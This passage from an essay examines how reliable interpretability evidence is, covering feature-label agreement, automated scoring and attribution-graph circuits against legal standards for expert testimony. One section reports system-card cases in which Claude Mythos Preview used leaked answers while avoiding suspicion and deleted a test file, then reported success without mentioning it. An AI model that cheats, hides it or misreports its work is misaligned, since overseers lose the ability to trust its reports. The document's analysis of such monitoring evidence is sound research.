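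The experts were most useful for spotting features with no coherent pattern. The automatic thresholds labeled only 10% of these features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The experts, with their classifiers, identified 67% to 87% of them as noisy. They were worse at recognizing good explanations, identifying 55% to 75% of them, compared with 84% for the thresholds.

The tool also influenced the judgment of one expert, who read the suggested descriptions before the passages. For one feature the suggestion was "missing", and the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. The expert then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the verdict. The same happened with two other features. The other two experts read the passages first and had no such reversals. Three reversals by one person are only an anecdote, but they resemble Carlson's situation,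 since he had adopted a colleague's report before he saw the tire. They also show that a suggestion can mislead in either direction, since here it made the expert too hard on a correct description.

### Why agreement varies so much between tasks

Other studies from 2026 report agreement ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked people to judge.

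The clearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked the same people two questions about the same features. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders separately reviewed 40 features. For each one, the agent had written an account of how the feature's effect on the output relates to what activates it. The researchers agreed on whether this account was plausible enough to pass for 37 features, with a kappa of 0.83. They agreed on only 28, with a kappa of 0.58, when asked whether what activates the feature and its effect on the output expressed the same concept, different but connected concepts, or unconnected ones. The second question is harder because the answer depends on how broadly someone understands a concept. For example, one person might treat "cute" as part of the idea of a kitten, while another might treat it as a separate idea connected to it.

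Agreement also depends on which cases people are given. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, medium and high scores, which probably included some obvious successes and failures. The DECODE software selected borderline cases, on which two equally skilled people will agree less often.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. Nine people rated each of two chatbots that answer questions about the parts of image models. They scored the chatbots' answers, not feature labels, from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. Pairs of raters gave the same score 32% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged −0.02 for one chatbot and −0.01 for the other, so there was no agreement beyond chance. Experts gave both chatbots an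 overall average of about 3.8, while beginners gave one about 4.2 and the other about 4.4.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the low kappas to these differences in strictness. They argue that the raters were consistent in practice, because their scores were within one point of each other 76% to 78% of the time. This argument is weak, because two people who each picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would match exactly 33% of the time and come within one point 78% of the time, which is almost what the study found. These figures therefore can't rule out guessing. The kappas may also be low because the answers were all about equally good, which would leave the raters few real differences to agree about.

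At the other extreme, *C²R* (2026) reports that three university recruits with high-school-level English repeated a language model's predictions of whether each of 30 features would be active, and that their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time. The question had only two possible answers, and percentage agreement also tends to be high when one answer is much more common than the other. The correlation between the scores derived from the people's answers and the model's was less striking, at 0.74.

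| What people judged | Who judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an account of a feature passes (Liu and colleagues) | 2 researchers | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| How a feature's causes and effects relate (Liu and colleagues) | 2 researchers | 70% | 0.58 |
| What is wrong with a feature or its description (Kim and colleagues) | 3 researchers | – | 0.48–0.66 |
| Quality of a chatbot's answers, from 1 to 5 (Chouman and colleagues) | 9 people of mixed expertise | 32% | About 0 |
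| Whether a feature will be active (*C²R*) | 3 non-experts and a language model | 97.3% | – |

An analyst who cites high agreement should have to say what people agreed about. A regulator can learn very little from agreement on whether a feature will be active on "keys" about whether analysts would agree that another feature represents deception.

### A hundred and one features called "plural nouns"

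Even a true label that analysts agree on may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features from two small language models that experts had labeled by hand for an earlier project. The experts had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times, on features in several layers and kinds of component. The totals may be slightly off, since McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, not 722, and the paper mentions only one duplicate.

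McCann measures how much a label narrows the search for a feature. If there are N features, and nₐ of them have label a, the information in the labels is

I = log₂N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂nₐ

The result is in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of N features takes log₂N bits, and the sum is the average number still needed after reading the feature's label. For example, suppose four of eight features are labeled "plural nouns" and the other four each have a unique label. Without labels, picking one out takes 3 bits. Half the time the label identifies the feature, and half the time it leaves four candidates, which takes 2 more bits. On average 1 bit remains, so the labels provide 2 of the 3. For the 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

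All 101 features may respond to plural nouns, so their shared label isn't necessarily a mistake. But the experts' notes show that the features differed. Some were active in algebra or scientific writing, and others in several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had hedges in them such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which a reader who sees only the label would miss.

The exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural, so the experts apparently focused on that part of grammar, and labels from a broader selection might overlap less. On the other hand, McCann matched only labels with identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) counted as different. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as much, but did not test this.

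McCann proposes a stricter test that takes its near misses from similar features. The examiner finds one text that activates only the labeled feature and another that activates only a similar one, and a judge picks the text that better fits the label. If the label describes both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. "Plural nouns in algebra" should do better than "plural nouns" if algebra is what sets the feature apart. McCann has not yet applied the test to the 722 features, but a company should want the result before it builds an alarm on one of several features called "deception".

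### A safety conclusion that uses labels

AI developers already use labeled features in their published safety assessments. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a report of a model's test results) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes an episode in which the model came across the correct answers to a task it was supposed to solve. The model then chose a confidence interval, a range of likely values, that it described as "tight but not implausibly tight", while features related to avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features related to rationalizing theft and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model regarded its own explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse.

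Under *Kumho Tire*, the specific question is whether an analyst can reliably tell, from these features in this transcript, that the model knew it was cheating and hid it. Showing that sparse autoencoders often produce meaningful features isn't enough.

There is good evidence that the model hid it, but most of that evidence doesn't depend on the labels. The model reasoned in writing about how to avoid raising suspicion. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a separate tool that turns activations into sentences, and its output described a strategy to cheat while keeping plausible deniability. The features add less evidence than they seem to, because the model was already writing about suspicion, and a feature that tracks any text about suspicion would also have been active.

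The claim about the disingenuous excuse depends more on the labels, since the model had written that its actions were unintentional. But a feature that responds to all excuses, sincere or not, would fit the episode equally well. A good near-miss test would be a transcript in which the model made an honest mistake and explained it. If the "theft rationalization" feature were inactive there, Anthropic's reading would be much more convincing, and evidence from a similar case would help answer *Kumho Tire*'s question.

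Anthropic gives readers more to examine than Carlson gave the judge. The card shows the passages that most strongly activate the features and the words the features promote. An outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, adds that Anthropic identified the causally important features with gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. That estimate doesn't show whether "avoiding suspicion" is the right name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) finds a similar tension in Anthropic's earlier work, where the company distinguished its features from human concepts but seemed to rely on the two matching.

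It would also help to know how often each feature is active when nothing is wrong. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it used the verbalizer to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found them in 7 of about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use. In staged audits, 7.6% of turns showed such signs, either in the verbalizer's output or in the model's own words. Counting how often the "avoiding suspicion" feature is active in ordinary use would show how unusual its activity was in the cheating episode.

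The card also describes a case where the expected feature was missing. The model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, yet Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its autoencoders were too limited, perhaps too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but Carlson also had a reason for discounting each sign that didn't fit, and readers should ask what result from the features would have counted against the conclusion. Anthropic says it had not tested whether this awareness affected what the model did.

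Two months later, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that it had again been unable to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. It suggested that either the features did not exist or its "procedure for interpreting features is inadequate." If the procedure is inadequate, it may also have mislabeled some of the features that Anthropic did find.

### What labelers learn from their mistakes

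In ordinary practice, analysts usually don't find out which of their labels are wrong, which makes long experience with features a weaker reason for trust. An analyst writes "plural nouns" and goes on to the next feature, and nothing in the database distinguishes a wrong label from a right one. The analyst also rarely faces consequences for a mistake, unless someone builds on the label and traces a failure back to it. By Denbeaux and Risinger's conditions, having labeled 5,000 features this way is weak evidence of skill.

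But labeling has a big advantage over inspecting burst tires, because the analyst can run the model again. Someone who believes that a feature tracks plural nouns can type "children" and see the feature's activity within seconds, and the analyst's opinion can't influence the result. One of the DECODE experts asked for this ability, since the tool showed only fixed passages. Analysts who wrote down a prediction before each test would get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning a skill, and would also build up a record of their mistakes.

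Researchers can arrange similar feedback for image models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. They also created pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature is labeled "red wings", its activity should change when only the color of the wings changes.

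Feedback about when a feature is active can teach an analyst to predict its activity, but not to recognize what a model knows or intends. No one can type in a sentence and find out whether Claude Mythos Preview regarded its excuse as disingenuous, so an analyst could make thousands of such judgments without ever learning which were right.

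## How people interpret circuits, and where they must choose

An analyst who describes a circuit claims more than one who labels a feature, because the description covers several groups of features and how they act on one another to produce an answer. The analyst can also run a test that Carlson never had for a tire, by changing one group inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

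Much recent work on circuits uses attribution graphs, which Anthropic presented in two papers in March 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt, with arrows showing how they influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

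### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable stand-in for part of the model. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. The transcoder is another network that learns to predict these blocks' outputs, using features that are mostly inactive. Because it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding a set of activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

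Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a small research model, leaving out the easiest prompts, and it chose the same next word as the original only 50% of the time. So for each prompt they study, they add corrections, called error nodes, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but because the corrections force this match, it isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

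With attention fixed, one active feature's direct influence on another is simple to calculate:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1, two-thirds of the "Texas" feature's input comes from "Dallas".

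Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It scores each feature by adding up the strengths of all its routes to the answer, including indirect ones. Suppose the "Texas" feature provides half the input to a "say Austin" feature, which provides 40% of the input to the answer. That route has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default, the software keeps the features responsible for about 80% of the total influence.

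Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to keep the graphs readable. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a threshold of 95% left 236, so an analyst who sees only the smaller graph can't consider the other 181.

### How Dallas leads to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might recall Texas first, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "Austin", read the passages that activated its features, and grouped the features under names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and together these promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas"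 to "Austin", so they concluded that the model uses both the two-step path through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

The software calculated the connections, but people decided which features to group together. One feature in the "Texas" group is active on text about law and government in Texas. It belongs there if only the feature's state matters for this prompt, and deciding that requires judging the prompt as well as the feature.

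Ameisen and colleagues describe grouping features as "inherently somewhat subjective". They group features by the passages that activate them, the words they promote or their connections, depending on what is "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism." This is reasonable for illustrating a mechanism but risky for proving one, because an analyst who chooses the criterion to suit the claim can make the graph look more orderly than it is. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their own groups were, and left readers to judge.

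| Step | What the software computes | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Features that imitate parts of the model | How many features to train, and how strongly to limit their activity |
| Trace | Each active feature's influence on the others | Which prompt and which output to explain |
| Prune | Each feature's total influence on the answer | Where to cut, and which features to keep regardless |
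| Group | Nothing, when people group by hand | Which features play the same role |
| Name | Passages that activate each feature, and words it promotes | What to call the group |
| Summarize | Connections between groups | Which routes to draw |
| Intervene | Effects on other groups and on the answer | What to change, how strongly and in which layers |

Interpreting a circuit is slow, though faster than starting a research project from nothing. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can see key mechanisms "pop out" in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. This quick recognition resembles what Kahneman and Klein describe in experienced nurses, but Lindsey and colleagues give no error rate for the mechanisms that pop out.

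The paper estimates that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. This admission is useful because the published examples all come from the successes, and the paper calls its diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". But the figure is not an accuracy rate, since analysts can be satisfied by a wrong account and may find a correct one too tangled to be satisfying.

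### What an intervention can correct

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. They also ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

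The tests could have shown that the interpretation was wrong. If the shortcut from Dallas had produced the answer alone, replacing Texas with California should have left the answer at "Austin". An analyst who had put the groups in the wrong order, or included one that didn't matter, would have had a good chance of finding out.

Some confirmations are much less informative than others. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment uses the same fixed connections that the software used to draw the arrow. The drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may therefore do little more than repeat the original calculation. Effects further along the chain are better evidence, and a change in the model's answer is the best.

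They also checked the arrows more systematically by removing, one at a time, every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image generators, reports median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 across three models. These correlations are high enough for the graphs to be useful for finding hypotheses, but too low for anyone to trust a single arrow without testing it.

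Interventions are less helpful for naming groups of features. Even the swap with California doesn't show whether a group represents Texas or Austin, because replacing an "Austin" group with a "Sacramento" group would have the same result. A better test would be to ask the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. "Texas" features should be active again and promote "Houston", while "Austin" features should not.

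A different model provides some evidence for "Texas". In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same task through individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and grouped those neurons automatically. When they switched off a group associated with capital cities, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas", which had a probability of 93.4%. We would expect this if the model had worked out the state and then lost the instruction to name its capital.

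In Anthropic's work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues used example passages to label one feature as representing sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. An intervention could easily have missed this mistake, because suppressing the feature on 36 + 59 should disrupt the final digit under either label. A better test is 37 + 58, which also ends in 5 but adds numbers ending in 7 and 8, so the feature should respond only if the first label is right. The researchers could see such differences because they charted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They made numerous labeling mistakes even on addition, and they expected to do worse with features for refusing a request, which have many shades of meaning.

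A successful intervention can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. When researchers suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. An analyst who had stopped after the first test would have had a simple but probably wrong explanation.

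Analysts also need to know whether the grouping explains anything beyond the features' influence, because changing any set of influential features may alter the answer, whatever they have in common. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) therefore compares named groups with other features chosen only to match their total influence. If changing those other features turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" just as often, the result would be evidence that the "Texas" features are influential, but not that they belong together as a group.

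### What the graphs leave out

Copying the original model's attention patterns makes the arithmetic possible but leaves those patterns unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right option but not how it identified that option as right. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

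Error nodes hide other steps. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they can leave out a feature that mattered because something had switched it off.

These gaps matter especially when an analyst finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss computation relevant to safety, and say that a clean result should reduce suspicion only modestly. So a regulator who sees no "deception" group in a graph learns little about whether the model is deceptive.

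Researchers have started to fill the largest gap. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a 2026 extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that also replaces attention with readable parts. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, offers the extension for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and has redone the Dallas graph with attention included. More complete graphs still require human judgment. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images, but human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

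### Does the Dallas circuit appear elsewhere?

Other groups soon began to reproduce the method. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* studied a mechanism that researchers already understood, which was sensible because they could compare the graph with what they knew.

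Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran the broadest test of the two-step circuit in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, and traced each in Gemma 2 2B. A language model grouped the features and found a group for the state or country in 97 of the 100 cases. In two of the other three, people found the right features in the graph, but the language model had not grouped them. In the last, the pruned graph had no such features.

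The result is impressive, but the language model was given each question while grouping, so it could easily have predicted that there should be a group called "Texas". A human analyst who knows the question has the same advantage, or bias. The interventions partly address this concern, since suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely.

Not every circuit carries over so well. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied another common recipe, which looks for attention heads, to four tasks in three models of about a billion parameters. The recipe worked on all of them, but the circuit it identified differed from model to model.

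### When several circuits fit

Careful analysts could also disagree about a single model when several accounts fit it perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

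They first found circuits and then interpreted them, as most circuit analysts do. They listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one alone, and 85 computed XOR without error. For each of the 85, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can have two readings because the person interpreting it has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If "on" means above 0.5, the neuron computes OR. If it means above 1.5, the neuron computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some combinations of readings but can leave many others.

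They also tried the reverse order, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. In this kind of intervention test, changing a step in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this test did not single out an explanation.

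As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. That seems fair, but we can't infer from these counts how many explanations fit the Dallas prompt.

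### Instability and its causes

Disagreement can also come from having too little data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three well-known tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. They used a family of automatic methods that pick out important connections, not attribution graphs. They redrew the example prompts at random 100 times, found a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits:

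J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 10 of them, their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The average in the study was 0.561. Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits that had an overlap of only 0.07 to 0.09 with a typical circuit for the same task. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redraws.

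More data or better methods could reduce this kind of instability, but the ties in the XOR network would remain even with unlimited data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report that an improved method made circuits change much less when they redrew the data. But they attribute the changes caused by rewording prompts to the model itself, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. Two analysts who study the same task with different wording could therefore disagree even if both correctly describe what they saw.

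### When two competent analysts disagree

How much a disagreement matters depends on what the analysts claim. Suppose one analyst reads a neuron in the XOR network as OR and another reads it as AND, and both accounts reproduce every output. If each claims only to have found an account that predicts the network's behavior, both are right. If each claims to have found the algorithm the network uses, they cannot both be right, but the fact that one account reproduces every output is no reason to reject the other.

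The analysts need a test on which their predictions differ, as with "plural nouns" and "words ending in s". If no such test exists, they would have to agree on a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since it seems odd to dismiss a quite different explanation for having one extra node.

An engineer who only wants to change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" can use any explanation that predicts the change. An analyst writing a safety file on how a model reaches its decisions should report the rival explanations that passed the same tests, or say that nobody looked for any.

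### What circuit analysts learn from their mistakes

A circuit analyst can get quick, independent feedback, just as a labeler can by trying a feature on new text. For example, the analyst can predict that swapping Texas for California will produce "Sacramento" and then run the experiment. People who do this hundreds of times could become good at judging which groups matter and in what order.

How much people learn from interpreting a circuit depends on whether they make predictions that can fail. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and names before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But they did not formally register their hypotheses in advance or compare them blind. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. If a wrong prediction had a 5% chance of seeming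 to succeed at each of ten independent layers, it would seem to succeed at one or more of them about 40% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but some wrong predictions would still be counted as successes.

They often also had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. A strong push can have a clear effect on the output without showing how much the group of features normally contributes.

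People get much weaker feedback on the judgments that interventions don't test. Someone who has traced 500 graphs may never have learned which groups they misnamed, which features they put in the wrong group, or which important steps the pruning removed. Addition was unusual because the researchers could chart what each feature did on every problem, which is how they discovered they had been mislabeling features.

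## Explanations written and graded by language models

Nobody could check 30 million features on ordinary text by hand as thoroughly as Ameisen and colleagues checked their features on addition. Researchers therefore often have one language model write the labels and another grade them, and a person may never read the passages behind a particular label.

### From simulation to detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Their scorer used each label to predict the neuron's activation on every word of a passage, a step they called simulation. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

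r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation on word i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose the explainer has labeled a neuron "the word 'keys'", and the scorer uses that label on a five-word sentence:

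| | The | old | keys | open | doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is about 62, so the score is about 0.97. That is close to perfect, even though the label missed one of the two active words and "plural nouns" would have covered both. The score is high because the strong activation on "keys" counts for much more than the weak one on "doors". Correlation also ignores scale, so a scorer that predicted 1 for "keys" instead of 10 would have received the same score.

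Most of the labels scored poorly, even on this lenient measure. Only about one in 300 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL received a label that scored 0.8 or more.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to predict a number for every word. Many researchers now use detection scoring, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues applied to millions of sparse autoencoder features. The scorer only has to decide whether a feature is active anywhere in each passage, and the score is the share of correct answers. If the five words above were five separate passages, a scorer using the explanation "the word 'keys'" would get four right, for a score of 80%, but would find only half of the active ones. This mistake looks worse under detection than under simulation, but detection doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds.

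Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) published their detection prompts in *C2R*. Their explainer received 15 passages with the active words marked and wrote a label of at most 30 words. The scorer, GPT-5-mini, received the label and 15 new passages and listed those in which it predicted the feature would be active.

One label in the study was for words describing round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 test passages described something round, such as a crater or a flying disc. Nine had nothing to do with shapes. The remaining passage mentioned "the eleventh round" of a racing series, and only this passage could distinguish a feature for round shapes from a feature for the words "round" and "circular". A label that was wrong only on this passage would still have scored 14 out of 15, or 93%. That is higher than the average for any of the study's five types of autoencoder, which ranged from 88%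 to 92%.

### What a high score leaves open

A detection test can be easy because its inactive passages are often random text, which seldom comes close to fitting the label. The test also can't distinguish between the 101 features that share the label "plural nouns". Because DECODE's automatic thresholds relied on scores alone, they accepted the descriptions of most features that had no coherent pattern.

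Huang, Geiger and colleagues put the GPT-4 labels through harder tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. They also tested whether changing a neuron's activation had the effect its label implied. For example, if a neuron represents the year in a sentence, copying its activation from a sentence about 2001 into one about 2003 should push the model toward answers that fit 2001. They found that even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

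The failed interventions are weaker evidence against the labels than the failed predictions are. A model may spread one concept over many neurons, so changing one of them might do nothing even if its label correctly describes its activity. Sparse autoencoder features may also do better than neurons, since researchers designed them to be easier to interpret. But researchers calculate a simulation score without changing anything in the model, so the score can't show that the model uses a feature the way its label implies.

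A high score doesn't show that the model learned anything, either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. When they labeled and scored the features automatically, those from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models across model sizes and layers.

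In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random values, so the autoencoder could learn much less from the data. Its features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of using features to edit the model's behavior, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

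The labels can be accurate despite these results. A feature in a random network may be active almost only on "circular", and a label that predicts this deserves a high score. But if a company reports a score of 0.90 and a random baseline scores 0.87, the 0.90 is little evidence that the company has found something the model learned.

### When the scorer matches people

Jin and colleagues had three non-experts read the same example passages as the explainer and summarize what each feature responded to. Each annotator then made 450 predictions, 15 for each of the 30 features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, with each annotator differing from the model on 10 to 15 predictions.

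Agreement of 97.3% is well above chance. If the feature was active in about a third of the passages, as in the example about round shapes, two judges answering independently at that rate would agree 56% of the time. Kappa would then be about 0.94, higher than for any pair of human experts in the labeling studies.

The model and the annotators agreed less on how good each label was. The correlations between their scores for the 30 features were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. One reason may be that each feature had only 15 test passages, so a single different answer moved its score by almost seven percentage points. The model may therefore be a better substitute for people when researchers average over many features than when they decide whether to trust one label.

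Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, a larger model from the same developer. The average score for each type of autoencoder changed by less than one percentage point, which is reassuring, but the two models may well make the same mistakes.

The scorer's agreement with people shows that it applies labels to passages much as an ordinary reader does, which is a good reason to let it take over this tedious task. The agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the people worked from the same examples as the explainer. If those examples had left out the Italian words that activate a feature, as happened in one case from Liu and colleagues, a person and a model would both probably have labeled the feature "the". Checking the feature's measured activity on the passages where the annotators and the model differed would be more informative, because it could show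 who was right.

### Turning activations directly into text

Some newer systems don't use example passages at all. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe a feature from its direction, which is the fixed pattern of activations that the autoencoder associates with it. They add this pattern to the model's own activations partway through its layers, while the model is processing a prompt that asks for an explanation:

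h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the model's activation pattern at one position in the prompt, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the patterns at the chosen positions, and α sets how strongly to add the direction. The layers after that point generate a description. The prompt is the same for every feature, so the added direction is the only clue to what the feature means.

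The model can't do this well without training, so Meng and colleagues trained the later layers to reproduce Neuronpedia's existing labels for up to 48,000 features. Another language model then judged whether descriptions of features that weren't in the training set agreed with their Neuronpedia labels. The best version, based on a model with 27 billion parameters, produced descriptions that agreed for 56.1% of 1,000 features with especially good reference labels. For features from a late layer, a version based on a model with one billion parameters did so only 4% to 7% of the time.

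Meng and colleagues call labels based on passages superficial because such labels describe what the passages have in common instead of what the feature represents. But their own system learned from labels of that kind, and they graded it by how often its descriptions matched them. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "friendship" when it actually responds to misspellings, the system loses credit for describing it correctly. They had a language model filter out poor labels first, which should help, and they acknowledge that agreement with a reference doesn't prove a description correct.

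Their interventions are better evidence that the text depends on the direction. Adding two directions together produced a description that combined both meanings, and reversing a direction shifted the meaning accordingly. A system that had only learned to write plausible labels would be unlikely to do this. The experiments still can't show that the model being studied uses the feature as the text describes.

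Other tools, such as the verbalizer Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describe what a model is computing at a particular moment. Their output is harder to check than a feature's label. Anyone can test the label "plural nouns" on new words, but no similar test exists for "the model is planning to hide its mistake". The activations also carry information about the conversation so far, so a verbalizer might produce that sentence because the conversation suggests it, and a person could make the same guess from the transcript alone.

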